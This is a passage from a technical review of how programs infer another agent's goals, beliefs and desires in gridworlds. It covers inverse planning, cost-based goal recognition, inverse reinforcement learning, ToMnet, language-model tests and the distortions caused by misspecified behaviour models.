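In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged which goal the agent had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched one agent make up to four trips to the same goal and then judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect path from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

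| Model | Goal at the moment | Goal at an earlier point | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

M1 and M3 did badly in the second experiment because their answer had to be the same for every point on a path. In the third experiment, M2 represented each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes on later trips. M3 and the participants both predicted that the agent would pass through the same place again. Participants became more confident that there was a subgoal when the detour was long, and when several trips from different starting points passed through the same cell. No single assumption about goals was best for all three tasks, so a planner may need to infer what kind of goal the other agent has,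 as well as which one.

These correlations measure how closely a model matches people's average ratings, not how accurate it is. If people share a bias, a model that matches them will share it too. A model can also correlate well with people while its probabilities are consistently too extreme.

The researchers also calculated how probable each model made the paths themselves, which is closer to what a planner needs than how well the model matches people's judgments. By this measure M2 was again the best model in the first experiment. But H, which had matched people almost as well as M2, made the paths even less probable than M1 did. This is limited evidence about real agents, because the researchers had designed the paths. Baker and colleagues also suspect that navigation is a favourable case, because people may have evolved both to move nearly optimally and to read others' movements well.

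The agents in these mazes knew where everything was. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to agents that see only part of their surroundings. In the main example, a student leaves the office to buy lunch and can see a Korean food truck. The student walks past it, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck and turns back to the Korean one. Sixteen people judged that the student most wanted Mexican food and had believed that the Mexican truck was round the corner, although it was not on campus that day. To reproduce this judgement, the model infers desires and beliefs together. It calculates what the student could see from each position, how that would change the student's beliefs, and which steps would then make sense. A model that assumes the student knows where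 every truck is cannot explain the walk round the corner.

### Scoring goals by the cost of a detour

The 2009 models need to know how good every action is, in every state, for every possible goal. That is easy for a maze of 153 cells but not for problems with billions of states. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to use an ordinary planner instead. For each goal, they run the planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the right order, and the other finds the cheapest plan that does not. The difference in cost is

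$$\Delta(g, O) = c(g, O) - c(g, \neg O)$$

where *O* is the sequence of observed actions and *c* is the cost of the cheapest plan of each kind. The likelihood of the observations follows from the difference:

$$P(O \mid g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\,\Delta(g,O)}}$$

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior as before. Suppose B has stepped right from cell 3. If B wants the apple, the shortest plan that includes this step takes five moves, and the shortest plan without it takes three. With a β of 1.10, the difference of two moves gives the step a likelihood of 0.1. If B wants the pear, it cannot avoid the step, so the likelihood is 1. With equal priors, the posterior probability that B wants the pear is 0.91, almost the same as the 0.90 from the step-by-step calculation.

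The method also works when the agent is inefficient or when the observer has missed some of the actions, in which case the planner fills in the gaps. In one example, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid reaches one of six possible goals by a path that is not the shortest to any of them. An earlier version of the method would have ruled out all six. The new version ranked other goals first after three steps and after seven, but put the true goal clearly ahead after step 11.

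The formula considers only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many such plans there are. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of four equally good plans, only one of which contains the observed actions. The formula gives those actions a probability of one half, although an agent choosing among the four plans at random would produce them only a quarter of the time. This could matter in an open gridworld, where two cells often have many shortest paths between them.

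For agents that simply travel from one place to another, a much simpler calculation is enough. Masters and Sardina (2018), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain*, first replaced the cost of the cheapest plan that avoids the observations with the cost of the cheapest plan of any kind. This changes the result only when every shortest path to a goal contains the observations. They then noticed that the cost of a route through the observed places has two parts: the cost of getting from the start to the agent's present position, and the cost of going on from there to the goal. The first part is the same for every goal, so it cannot affect their order. What remains is

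$$d(n, g) - d(s, g)$$

where *s* is the starting point, *n* is the agent's present position and *d* is the cost of the shortest path. If the priors are equal, the most likely goal is the one with the lowest result, meaning the one that the agent has come closest to reaching relative to where it began.

This formula is the nearest-target rule with one extra term. When B reaches cell 4, where the nearest-target rule gives a tie, the new formula gives 4 − 3 = 1 for the apple and 4 − 5 = −1 for the pear, so A picks the pear. A needs to remember only where B started. In tests on 990 path-planning problems, the formula always ranked the same goal first, or tied for first, as the full method did, though the probabilities usually differed a little. The formula doesn't include the length of B's path so far, so A can't use it to tell a direct walk from an aimless one.

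Both distances can also be calculated in advance if the starting points and goals are fixed, as in an airport with known entrances and gates. Otherwise, an observer that updates its estimate after every move may need too many planner runs. With 20 observations and ten goals, the method of Ramírez and Geffner needs 400 runs. Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Online Recognition of Navigation Goals Through Goal Mirroring*, reduced this to 210 by joining the path so far to a newly planned route from the agent's present position. They saved more runs by skipping the planner when the agent continued along a path they had already predicted, and by dropping any goal the agent was moving away from. Together, these two shortcuts cut the number of runs and the running time by over 80 per cent in simulated three-dimensional navigation. Dropping goals is risky if the agent can change its mind, because a dropped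 goal may become the right one.

### Agents that plan badly

In the noisy-rational model, the agent can slip, but it always knows the best route from wherever it is. Many mistakes, however, come from poor planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again. The length of each search is random, and the choice of which possibilities to explore is partly random.

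An observer cannot see these partial plans, so it has to infer them along with the goal. The program, called SIPS, keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the agent moves, SIPS gives more weight to the guesses whose plans led to that move. It extends a plan only when the plan has run out or no longer fits the situation, so it doesn't need a complete solution for every goal before it starts.

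One test environment was a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key worked only once, so an agent that used a key too early could lock itself out permanently. In another, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The comparison program used the noisy-rational model and had to calculate the value of each state in advance. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each program ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three-quarters of the agent's path.

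| Environment and number of goals | SIPS, ¼ of path | SIPS, ¾ of path | Noisy-rational, ¼ | Noisy-rational, ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi on a small grid (3) | 53 | 67 | 33 | 92 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74 | 74 | 33 | 33 |
| Block words (5) | 78 | 91 | 42 | 56 |
| Computer intrusion (20) | 65 | 87 | 5 | 5 |

The noisy-rational program's scores of 33 and 5 per cent are what guessing would achieve. In the larger environments it ran out of computing time before it had useful values, so these results reflect how much computation the method needs more than how well it models behaviour. The researchers also tested a version that was given in advance the states the agent would visit. It ranked the right gem first in 44 per cent of cases after a quarter of the path and in 80 per cent after three-quarters, so SIPS was better early on and slightly worse later. In the intrusion task, this version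 was better than SIPS throughout.

SIPS also had an advantage because many of the test paths came from the kind of agent it models, so the researchers ran further tests with other agents. When five people supplied the paths, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of cases in the gem maze and 73 per cent in the block task, after three-quarters of the path. The worst result was 43 per cent, in the block task, when the agent's estimate of its distance from the goal was much cruder than the model's. In the gem maze, accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent when the agent's estimate was better than the model's. An agent's goal may be easier to infer when the agent plans better than expected, even though the observer's model of it is wrong.

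*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake, unintended actions and temporary confusion about the goal. In one of its mazes, an agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses its key on the first door without collecting the other keys and gets stuck at the second. People who watched recognised the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door. The noisy-rational model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, which was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key. The model could not represent an agent that wants a gem it has just made impossible to reach.

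The block task produced a similar error. An agent that wanted to spell "pear" stacked "paer" by mistake. People still guessed "pear", while the noisy-rational model rated "reap" more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Over all the paths, the full model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the gem maze and 0.86 in the block task. In the gem maze, however, models that allowed only for unintended actions matched people slightly better than the full model when the agent had taken just a few false steps.

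### How early a program can recognise a goal

A planner needs to know the goal while there is still time to act on it, but many published accuracy figures make it hard to tell whether it would. Ramírez and Geffner counted a result as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place. In their block-stacking problems, where the goal was one of 20 possible words, the program was correct every time by this measure, even when it saw only a tenth of the actions. However, on average six words were tied at that point, and about two were tied when it saw half the actions.

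These results also required an optimal planner, which took around 20 minutes or longer per problem. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but its errors in plan costs led to errors about the goal. When it observed a tenth of the actions, it never had the true word among its top choices, and even when it observed all of them, it succeeded in only 73 per cent of cases.

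In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) used the same definition of success to test whether language models can recognise goals without special training. They compared the models with a program that counts landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. In the corridor, for example, every step to the right is a landmark for the pear. The models received a description of the task, a list of possible goals and some of the agent's actions. The table shows the percentage of the time that the true goal was among the top choices, averaged over all the problems in four kinds of task.

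| Actions seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 67 | 47 | 44 |
| 50% | 69 | 77 | 45 | 36 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 79 | 45 |

GPT-4o did no better with the complete plan than with a tenth of it, which suggests that it chose goals that seemed plausible in general and made little use of the agent's actions. When evidence was scarce, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, returned an average of 4.9 goals out of about 14.5, compared with 1.3 for the landmark program. This may explain part of its apparent lead over the landmark program at that stage, because a random selection of 4.9 goals would have included the right one about a third of the time.

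In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis about the agent, and a program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. This could help with a model like GPT-4o because the model doesn't have to combine the evidence itself. The result still depends on how good the estimates are.

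In the tests by Gusmão and colleagues and by Ramírez and Geffner, "10 per cent of the actions" means a random sample from the whole plan, which may include some of its last steps. A planner watching an agent sees only the beginning. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) reports results for the early part of a plan on Monroe, a standard benchmark with plans of about ten actions. When the program had seen at most a fifth of the plan, the true goal was among its top three in 65 per cent of cases. Once it had seen 30 per cent, its accuracy was 100 per cent, as was an older method's. Plans for different goals in Monroe diverge after a few actions. When plans share a long first stretch, as the routes to two neighbouring fruits would, no method can tell the goals apart that early without a good prior.

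In the gridworld of *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the observed agent has private penalties for crossing certain cells, so its best path can look wasteful to the observer. The observer can also move to get more information. *GRAIL* (2026) uses no planner. It learns one policy for each candidate goal by imitating examples, then ranks the goals by how well each policy matches the observed moves. In tests that included gridworlds, it often equalled or beat methods that learn by trial and error, particularly when it had seen few of the agent's moves.

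All of these programs choose from a list of goals, but *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) deals with cases where no list is supplied. Its method generates candidate goals from the observed actions, then tests them with Bayesian inference. For example, if an agent has put the letter *i* on top of the letter *n*, the program may propose that the agent is spelling "pink".

Even with a complete list of goals, inference can fail if the goal-pursuit rule is poor. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) presents a method for inferring both who is working together and what each team wants. It describes a case where a learned policy gives the agents' real actions a very low probability even under the correct hypothesis. All the hypotheses then have almost equally low scores, so their ranking is meaningless.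 Rescaling the scores to add up to one would hide the problem, because the resulting probabilities don't show whether the best hypothesis explains the actions well or is only slightly less bad than the others.

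## Learning desires and behaviour from data

Most of the programs described so far need someone to write the list of goals, the goal-pursuit rule or both. If A has records of how B or similar agents have behaved, it can learn part of the behaviour model from them. Researchers have used methods ranging from a simple decision tree, for the predators in the pursuit game, to a large language model. A then doesn't have to guess a rule such as "B wants the nearest fruit", but its predictions depend on how well the records cover the situations it will meet.

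### Inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It uses recorded paths, each a sequence of states and actions, and a description of how actions change the world. The reward function assigns each state or action a number that represents how much the agent values it. The method assumes that the agent behaves nearly optimally (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018, *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). A reward function is more useful to A than knowing only which fruit B wants. If A knows how much more B values the pear than the other fruit, it can predict whether B will still fetch the pear after someone has moved it farther away.

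A common way to score a candidate reward function is the maximum-entropy likelihood, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. When every action has a certain outcome, it is:

$$P(\tau \mid R) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp\left(\sum_t R(s'_t, a'_t)\right)}$$

Here τ is the observed path, *R* is the reward function, and the denominator sums over every path that B could have taken. This is the noisy-rational model applied to whole paths instead of single moves. A path that earns one more point than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The formula needs no β, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The program adjusts *R* to make the recorded paths as probable as possible.

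Suppose A has seen B walk once from cell 3 to the pear, and assumes that each step costs B one point. At least three reward functions make that walk B's best choice:

| Reward function | From cell 3 | From cell 2 | From cell 3, fruits swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear 10, apple 0 | Right, to the pear | Right, to the pear | Left, to the pear |
| Pear 10, apple 7 | Right, to the pear | Left, to the apple | Left, to the pear |
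| Cell 8 is worth 10, cell 0 nothing, whatever they hold | Right, to the pear | Right, to the pear | Right, to the apple |

The likelihood alone does not determine which reward function B has. If A compares only the two direct walks, B's walk has a probability of 0.9997 under the first reward function and 0.73 under the second. The probability would keep rising if a pear were worth 20 points, or 100. With so little data, the best fit is an infinite preference for pears, so A needs a prior that favours moderate values. The first and third reward functions give the walk the same probability because they differ only when someone moves the fruit.

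A could tell these three apart by watching B set off from cell 2, or by watching it after someone had swapped the fruits. Other differences would never show up in B's behaviour in this corridor. If the pear is worth 4 points and the apple −6, every path has the same probability as when they are worth 10 and 0, because B always takes exactly one fruit. The difference would show up if someone opened a door beside B that let it leave at once, without any fruit and without losing points. B would still fetch a pear worth 10, ending up with 5 points, but it would leave if the pear were worth 4, because the trip would lose it a point.

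Doering and colleagues state that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. This ambiguity does little harm while B faces the same choices as in the records, but it can badly mislead A when B faces a new one. A wrong assumption about how B pursues rewards adds more errors.

A program can also learn a policy directly, without a reward function, as *GRAIL* does for each candidate goal. A policy learned this way can include an agent's habitual detours, which a shortest-path planner would treat as mistakes. However, this method needs examples for every goal, so A would have to watch some trips to a plum before it could recognise another such trip.

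### Lasting preferences and the current goal

B's general preferences can differ from its current goal. B may prefer pears but go for the apple today, perhaps because the pear is out of reach. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) models the two separately. Each agent has a probability of choosing each object and a β, both of which persist across trips. On each trip, the agent draws one of the objects it can reach as its goal and walks there according to the noisy-rational model.

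Suppose A starts with no opinion about which fruit B prefers. In a simple version of this model, after B has taken *k* pears in *n* trips, the probability that it will choose the pear next time is

$$P(\text{pear}) = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

After B has taken a pear on eight trips out of eight, A puts the probability that B wants a pear on the next trip at 0.9. If B then steps to the left, A rates the two fruits equally likely, because that step is nine times as probable for an agent that wants the apple as for one that wants the pear. After a second step to the left, the probability that B wants the apple is 0.9. If B then takes the apple, A's estimate of B's preference changes only slightly, even though its estimate of B's current goal has changed completely. The probability of a pear on the following trip falls to 0.82.

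Counting can mislead, however, if B started next to the pear on all eight trips, because B may have wanted whatever was closest. Trips on which B walked past one fruit to reach the other show its preference more clearly.

### The Machine Theory of Mind network

Rabinowitz and colleagues had a neural network learn how character, goals and moves are related. Their network, ToMnet, makes its predictions in three steps:

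1. The "character net" turns each of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The result is a summary of what this agent is like.
2. The "mental state net" reads the current episode so far, along with the first summary, and produces a summary of the agent's present state.
3. The "prediction net" takes both summaries and the current board. It outputs the probability of each next action, the probability that the agent will take each object, and a map of the cells it will probably visit.

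The network is trained on the behaviour of many agents. An algorithm adjusts all three parts together so that the network assigns a higher probability to what the agents actually did, and nobody specifies what the numbers in the summaries should mean. The network's weights come to hold what the training agents have in common, and so act as a prior, while the summaries hold what is particular to one agent and change as the network receives more data about it.

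Most of the experiments used boards of 11 by 11 cells with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. In one set of experiments, the agents planned perfectly, and an episode ended when the agent took an object. Each agent usually valued one object far more than the rest, at close to one point, and lost 0.01 points per move, so crossing the board to reach that object was worthwhile. Given a single earlier episode, ToMnet made predictions for a new board that broadly matched the agent's behaviour. When its input contained only isolated moves from up to ten earlier episodes, its predictions improved with the number of moves. Even with no history, its predictions were better than chance because all the agents avoided pointless moves.

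The researchers then raised the penalty for each move to 0.5 points for a fifth of the agents. For these agents, two extra steps cancelled out the value of the best object, so they generally took the closest one. If an agent had gone out of its way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the orange object again from anywhere on the new board. If the agent had taken the closest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take a nearby one again. Unlike a simple count, the network had learned to allow for distance when judging preference.

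A harder test used agents that were neural networks. ToMnet learned from 120 of them and made predictions about another 120. Some agents were blind, some could see a five-by-five area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred each agent's kind from its past episodes. It also divided the sighted agents without memory into two groups, one that explored clockwise and one that explored anticlockwise. The researchers had not known about this difference, so they could not have built it into the model.

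### The false-belief test

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. A child who understands will expect the owner to look in the old place. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a gridworld version with agents that could see two cells in each direction. An agent passed its favourite object, a blue square, on the way to a star that it had to reach first. When it got to the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent saw the swap if it happened within two cells, and became much less likely to turn back towards the old location. Swaps farther away did not change how likely it was to turn back.

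ToMnet received the whole board as input, including the distant swaps. After training on 40 agents, it was tested on 40 new ones, with four past episodes for each. Its predictions followed the same pattern. After a distant swap, it still predicted that the agent would return to where the blue square had been. But its predictions did not sharply separate swaps the agent could see from those it could not, and they gave some probability to the agent reacting to an unseen change. The results were similar when the training boards contained no swaps.

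This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the network represents beliefs, because ToMnet could pass by learning that agents react to what is near them. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained another version to predict where an agent believed each object was. This required agents that reported their beliefs at every step, and the researchers acknowledge that such labels would be much scarcer outside a simulation. They present most of the results as graphs, which makes them hard to compare with the percentages in other studies.

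### When the test differs from the training

The agents in most of these tests were new to ToMnet, but they came from the same populations as the training agents and acted on the same kinds of board. In a preliminary experiment with agents that moved at random, a network trained on one population made worse predictions about another. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) is a stricter test, based on what infants understand about other people's actions.

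In each episode, a program watches eight short videos of an agent in a gridworld, then a ninth that comes in an expected and an unexpected version. The program succeeds if it finds the unexpected version more surprising, so guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time. In the preference task, for example, the agent goes to the same one of two objects in all eight videos, and that object is always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places, and the program should predict that the agent will go to the same object in its new location.

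Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks inspired by ToMnet, with 28,000 episodes available for training and validation. Agents in these episodes showed preferences only between objects right next to them, and made longer trips only when there was a single object. The test required the networks to combine what they had learned about preferences and longer trips. The table shows the percentage of pairs each approach judged correctly, with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' later model for comparison.

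| What the program has to expect | Three networks | Hierarchical Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| An agent follows its preferred object to a new place | 26–48 | 99.7 |
| A new agent need not share the first agent's preference | 48–50 | 99.2 |
| An efficient agent takes the short path once a wall has moved | 93–99 | 94.9 |
| An inefficient agent may go on being inefficient | 50–73 | 96.6 |
| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its way | 47–63 | 99.7 |

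The networks had learned how agents pursue a goal but not how they choose one. Two of the three had in effect learned the nearest-target rule. In about 70 per cent of preference trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had done before. The third network did worse than chance because it expected the agent to return to the same place, a mistake that the third reward function in the corridor would also cause.

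The Bayesian model did so well partly because its designers had built in the right structure, including preferences, efficiency and how keys work. It also received the exact positions of objects, while the networks worked from video frames. The result shows how much the right assumptions help when they fit the world, but not that such a model would be easy to write for a messier world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name the extra design work as the model's main drawback.

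### Networks with separate beliefs and desires

More recent systems combine learning with some of this structure. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a fixed list of intentions, such as "pick up an onion" in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. A network learns to give each intention a probability, using labels from the game. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the ToMnet design to teams, so one network can predict several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different observers.

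Doering and colleagues separate desires, beliefs and predictions most fully. Their network uses ten earlier walks to estimate how much a simulated pedestrian likes each of 24 places. It then compares these estimates with five recent walks to estimate which places the pedestrian believes are closed. If the pedestrian has stopped visiting a favourite place, they probably believe it is closed. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only these two sets of estimates and a summary of the current path, so a user can change an estimate and see how the prediction changes.

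The network trained on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians. The next table shows how often its top choice was the true destination. Neither the pedestrians in this test nor their combinations of false beliefs appeared in the training data. A random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time.

| Method | ¼ of path | ½ of path | ¾ of path | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited place | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
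| Network, current path only | 10 | 28 | 41 | 44 |
| Network with earlier walks and belief and desire labels, but no separation | 18 | 29 | 41 | 45 |
| Network with separate beliefs and desires | 17 | 38 | 52 | 56 |
| Inverse planning with a hand-written movement rule | 30 | 40 | 58 | 94 |

Separating beliefs and desires helped the network once it had seen half the path, but inverse planning was still better throughout. Inverse planning used each pedestrian's past visits as its prior, and its hand-written rule matched how the simulated pedestrians moved. Its lead was largest at the end because it could identify the one destination that fitted the complete path. The network averages over all the positions on a path, so the final position has little effect on its prediction. Inverse planning would probably lose some of its advantage in a real setting, where nobody knows the true movement rule.

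Changing the network's estimates of preferences and beliefs mostly had the expected effect on its predictions. When the researchers replaced a new pedestrian's estimated preferences with a strong preference for one category, such as places to eat, the probability of a destination in that category rose by about 0.33 on average. Marking the true destination as closed made the network less likely to predict it. But the network was poor at detecting false beliefs, with an F1 score of 0.33 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). Removing the belief estimate changed the accuracy of the network's destination predictions by less than one percentage point.

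The pedestrians in this test were new but the places were not, and the network would need new training for another map.

### Predicting others with one's own policy

If A already has a policy of its own, it may not need a separate model of B. In Self Other-Modeling, the method of Raileanu and colleagues, an agent asks what goal would have made it act as the other did. Its network takes the state of the world, its own goal and a guess at the other agent's goal, and returns a probability for each action. To infer B's goal, A goes through the following steps:

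1. A begins by treating all of B's possible goals as equally likely.
2. After B moves, A runs its own network as if it stood in B's position, with its guess at B's goal in place of its own.
3. A compares the prediction with B's real move. It adjusts the guess, but not the network, so that the real move becomes more probable. It usually does this ten times per move.
4. A enters the most likely goal as B's and chooses its own next action.

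One test was a game on an eight-by-eight grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each of two players had a secret colour. Both players earned more for coins in either player's colour and lost points for the third colour, so each needed to find out the other's colour. The other tests were a contest for scarce ingredients and a task in which one player had to hold a door open for the other. Once trained, agents correctly inferred which of three to five possible goals the other had in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted an inference as correct only if it stayed right until the end of the game. In the first two games, 80 per cent of the correct inferences came within the first five steps.

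Two comparison programs learned to predict their partner's next move without inferring its goal. They were right about half the time, but did not learn from this which coins to pick up, and collected as many of the useless colour as of their partner's colour.

The projection fails when B would not act as A would in its place. If B can climb a wall that A has to walk round, A's policy gives B's actual steps a low probability even when it is given B's correct goal. The method also assumes that B knows A's goal, because A uses its own goal in place of B's guess about it. In the door game, the two players have different jobs, so an agent could interpret the other's moves only after learning both jobs itself. Inference was slower there, and the method beat the comparison programs by a smaller margin. Raileanu and colleagues left for future work partners that have different abilities or rewards,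 or that the agent first meets after training, so their accuracy figures are for partners it trained with.

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea with agents that plan using a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will unfold. An agent knows its own goals, so it can practise inferring them from its own actions and then apply the same skill to others. It also checks whether the goal and beliefs it has inferred would reproduce the other agent's actions. This check rules out explanations that don't fit the behaviour, but it can't choose between those that fit equally well, such as the three reward functions in the corridor.

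Wang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the projection is safe. Suppose the agent has a list of possible goals and measures how differently it would act under each. It will pick the right goal if the other agent pursues that goal in a way that differs from its own by less than half the gap between the right goal and any other. In the corridor, the gap is wide because the fruits lie in opposite directions. If both fruits were at the same end, even a small difference in how the two agents act could mislead A.

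One study tested its agents in battles from the video game StarCraft. When one member of a trained team was replaced with an agent from another training run, and a little further learning was allowed, the median win rate averaged 62.7 per cent over eight maps. The figure was 25.9 per cent for a rival system that learns with access to the whole team's information. The replacements had learned by the same method as their new teammates, so they were still fairly similar. Win rates also depend on much more than goal inference, so they are only indirect evidence of its accuracy.

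### Looking for a partner's goal inside a trained agent

An agent may learn to track its partner's goal even if no part of it was designed to do so. *Interpretability* researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a network's internal activity. A blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes a test on a nine-by-seven grid with three corridors. Two agents each had a private destination at the end of a corridor and lost points if they collided. A probe of one agent's internal activity predicted its partner's corridor with an F1 score of 0.34 at the start, no better than chance, and 0.90 by the fifth step.

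By then the partner may have been in or near its corridor, so the probe could have been detecting the partner's position rather than a prediction. Both agents also shared the same network weights, which the post calls a serious confound. Another experiment added the pattern for a particular corridor to an agent's internal activity, to see whether the agent would act as if its partner were going there. The agent's next action became slightly more or less likely, but its longer-term behaviour did not change. The information was present, but there is little evidence that the agent used it in the form the probe found.

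### Language models

A language model has already learned a lot about what people want, so it can guess B's goals without any records of B. Gusmão and colleagues tested this ability on planning puzzles rather than gridworlds, and the results were uneven. With only two possible goals and short plans, GPT-4o was right every time, even when it saw only a tenth of the actions. In a task about robots moving containers, with seven possible goals and plans of about 52 actions, GPT-5.4 included the true goal among its top choices in only 54 per cent of cases, even after seeing the whole plan. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B did so in 93 per cent. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's strongest model when the researchers ran the tests, and newer models may do better.

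The models' explanations give some clues to their errors. GPT-4o often named a relevant block and then gave scores that didn't reflect it, and it favoured goals near the top of the list. GPT-5.4 sometimes lost track of the state of the puzzle, and in one case it worked out an entirely wrong stack of ten blocks even though it had been given every action. It also tended to settle on one goal too early.

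The format may have contributed, because the models had to give their scores before their explanations. GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o, so it may have done more of its reasoning before answering. But Qwen 3.5-9B, another small model, produced even more text and was right in at most 25 per cent of cases, often because it returned no answer. Speed is also a problem for a planner that updates its prediction after every move. GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds per problem and GPT-OSS-20B, on the researchers' own computer, took around two minutes, while the conventional landmark program took about three seconds.

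*ToM2Vec* (2026) trains an agent to predict its partner's internal states as lists of numbers. These can represent several possible intentions at once, whereas a description in words usually commits the agent to one. The agent and its partner run on the same model during training because their internal states have to be comparable. As with Self Other-Modeling, the agent learns about a partner much like itself, and a partner built on a different model could be harder to predict.

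## How a wrong behaviour model distorts the inferred desire

Suppose B always takes the nearest fruit, however much it values the other one. A doesn't know this and assumes that B weighs the value of each fruit against the walk, at a cost of 0.1 points per step. B starts in cell 3 and takes the apple, three steps away, although the pear is only five steps away. If A's assumption were right, the apple would have to be at least as good a bargain:

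$$v_{\text{apple}} - 0.3 \;\ge\; v_{\text{pear}} - 0.5$$

A concludes that the pear is worth at most 0.2 points more to B than the apple, but B may value the apple at 1 point and the pear at 5.

Watching B for longer makes this worse. When B starts in cell 5 it takes the pear, and A concludes that the apple is worth at most 0.2 points more than the pear. A is now sure that B hardly cares which fruit it gets, and every further trip from these two cells will fit that conclusion. It doesn't help much if A allows for B making mistakes. With a step cost of 0.1, a noisy-rational agent needs a β of 11 to be as reliable as before. If such an agent had B's true values, the odds against it walking from cell 3 to the apple instead of the pear would be over a quintillion to one, so seeing B make that trip once would lead A to almost rule out those values.

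A will still predict B's moves correctly in this corridor, because an agent with no preference between the fruits would also take the nearest one. The error matters only when A uses the inferred desire for something else, such as choosing a fruit to bring to B, or when circumstances change. If someone installed a moving walkway that carried B from cell 3 to the pear without effort, A would expect B to ride it, but B would turn left as usual.

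*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes behavioural misspecification, in which a program has the wrong model of how the agent behaves, from statistical misspecification, in which the program's functions are too limited to represent the right answer. A larger network may fix statistical misspecification. If the behaviour model is wrong, however, a program can find exactly the reward function that the model implies, and that function may still differ from the agent's own.

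### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much damage such misreadings do. They simulated the agents, so they knew each one's true reward function. Their starting point was the Bellman equation, which a perfectly rational agent satisfies:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

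The value of a state *s* is the immediate reward expected from the best action, plus the discounted value of the state *s*′ it leads to. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of this equation.

| Part changed | What the biased agent does |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Picks better actions more often, but not always (the noisy-rational model) |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or its control over events |
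| Reward | Gives losses and gains different weights, and discounts large amounts of either |
| Sum of present and future reward | Cares about the best single moment instead of the total |
| Discount rate | Undervalues later rewards, or ignores everything beyond a few steps |

In one set of tests, Chan and colleagues used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states could each give a reward at one of four levels, so there were 64 possible reward functions. A simulated observer watched up to 30 of the agent's moves and used Bayes' rule to infer which reward function the agent had. The observer's score was based on the probability it gave to the true one.

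The observer's inferences were very poor when it assumed a noisy-rational agent but the agent had some other bias. In some cases, the observer would have done better to ignore the agent's behaviour and keep its prior. This can happen because misread evidence moves probability away from the truth and makes the observer more confident in a wrong conclusion.

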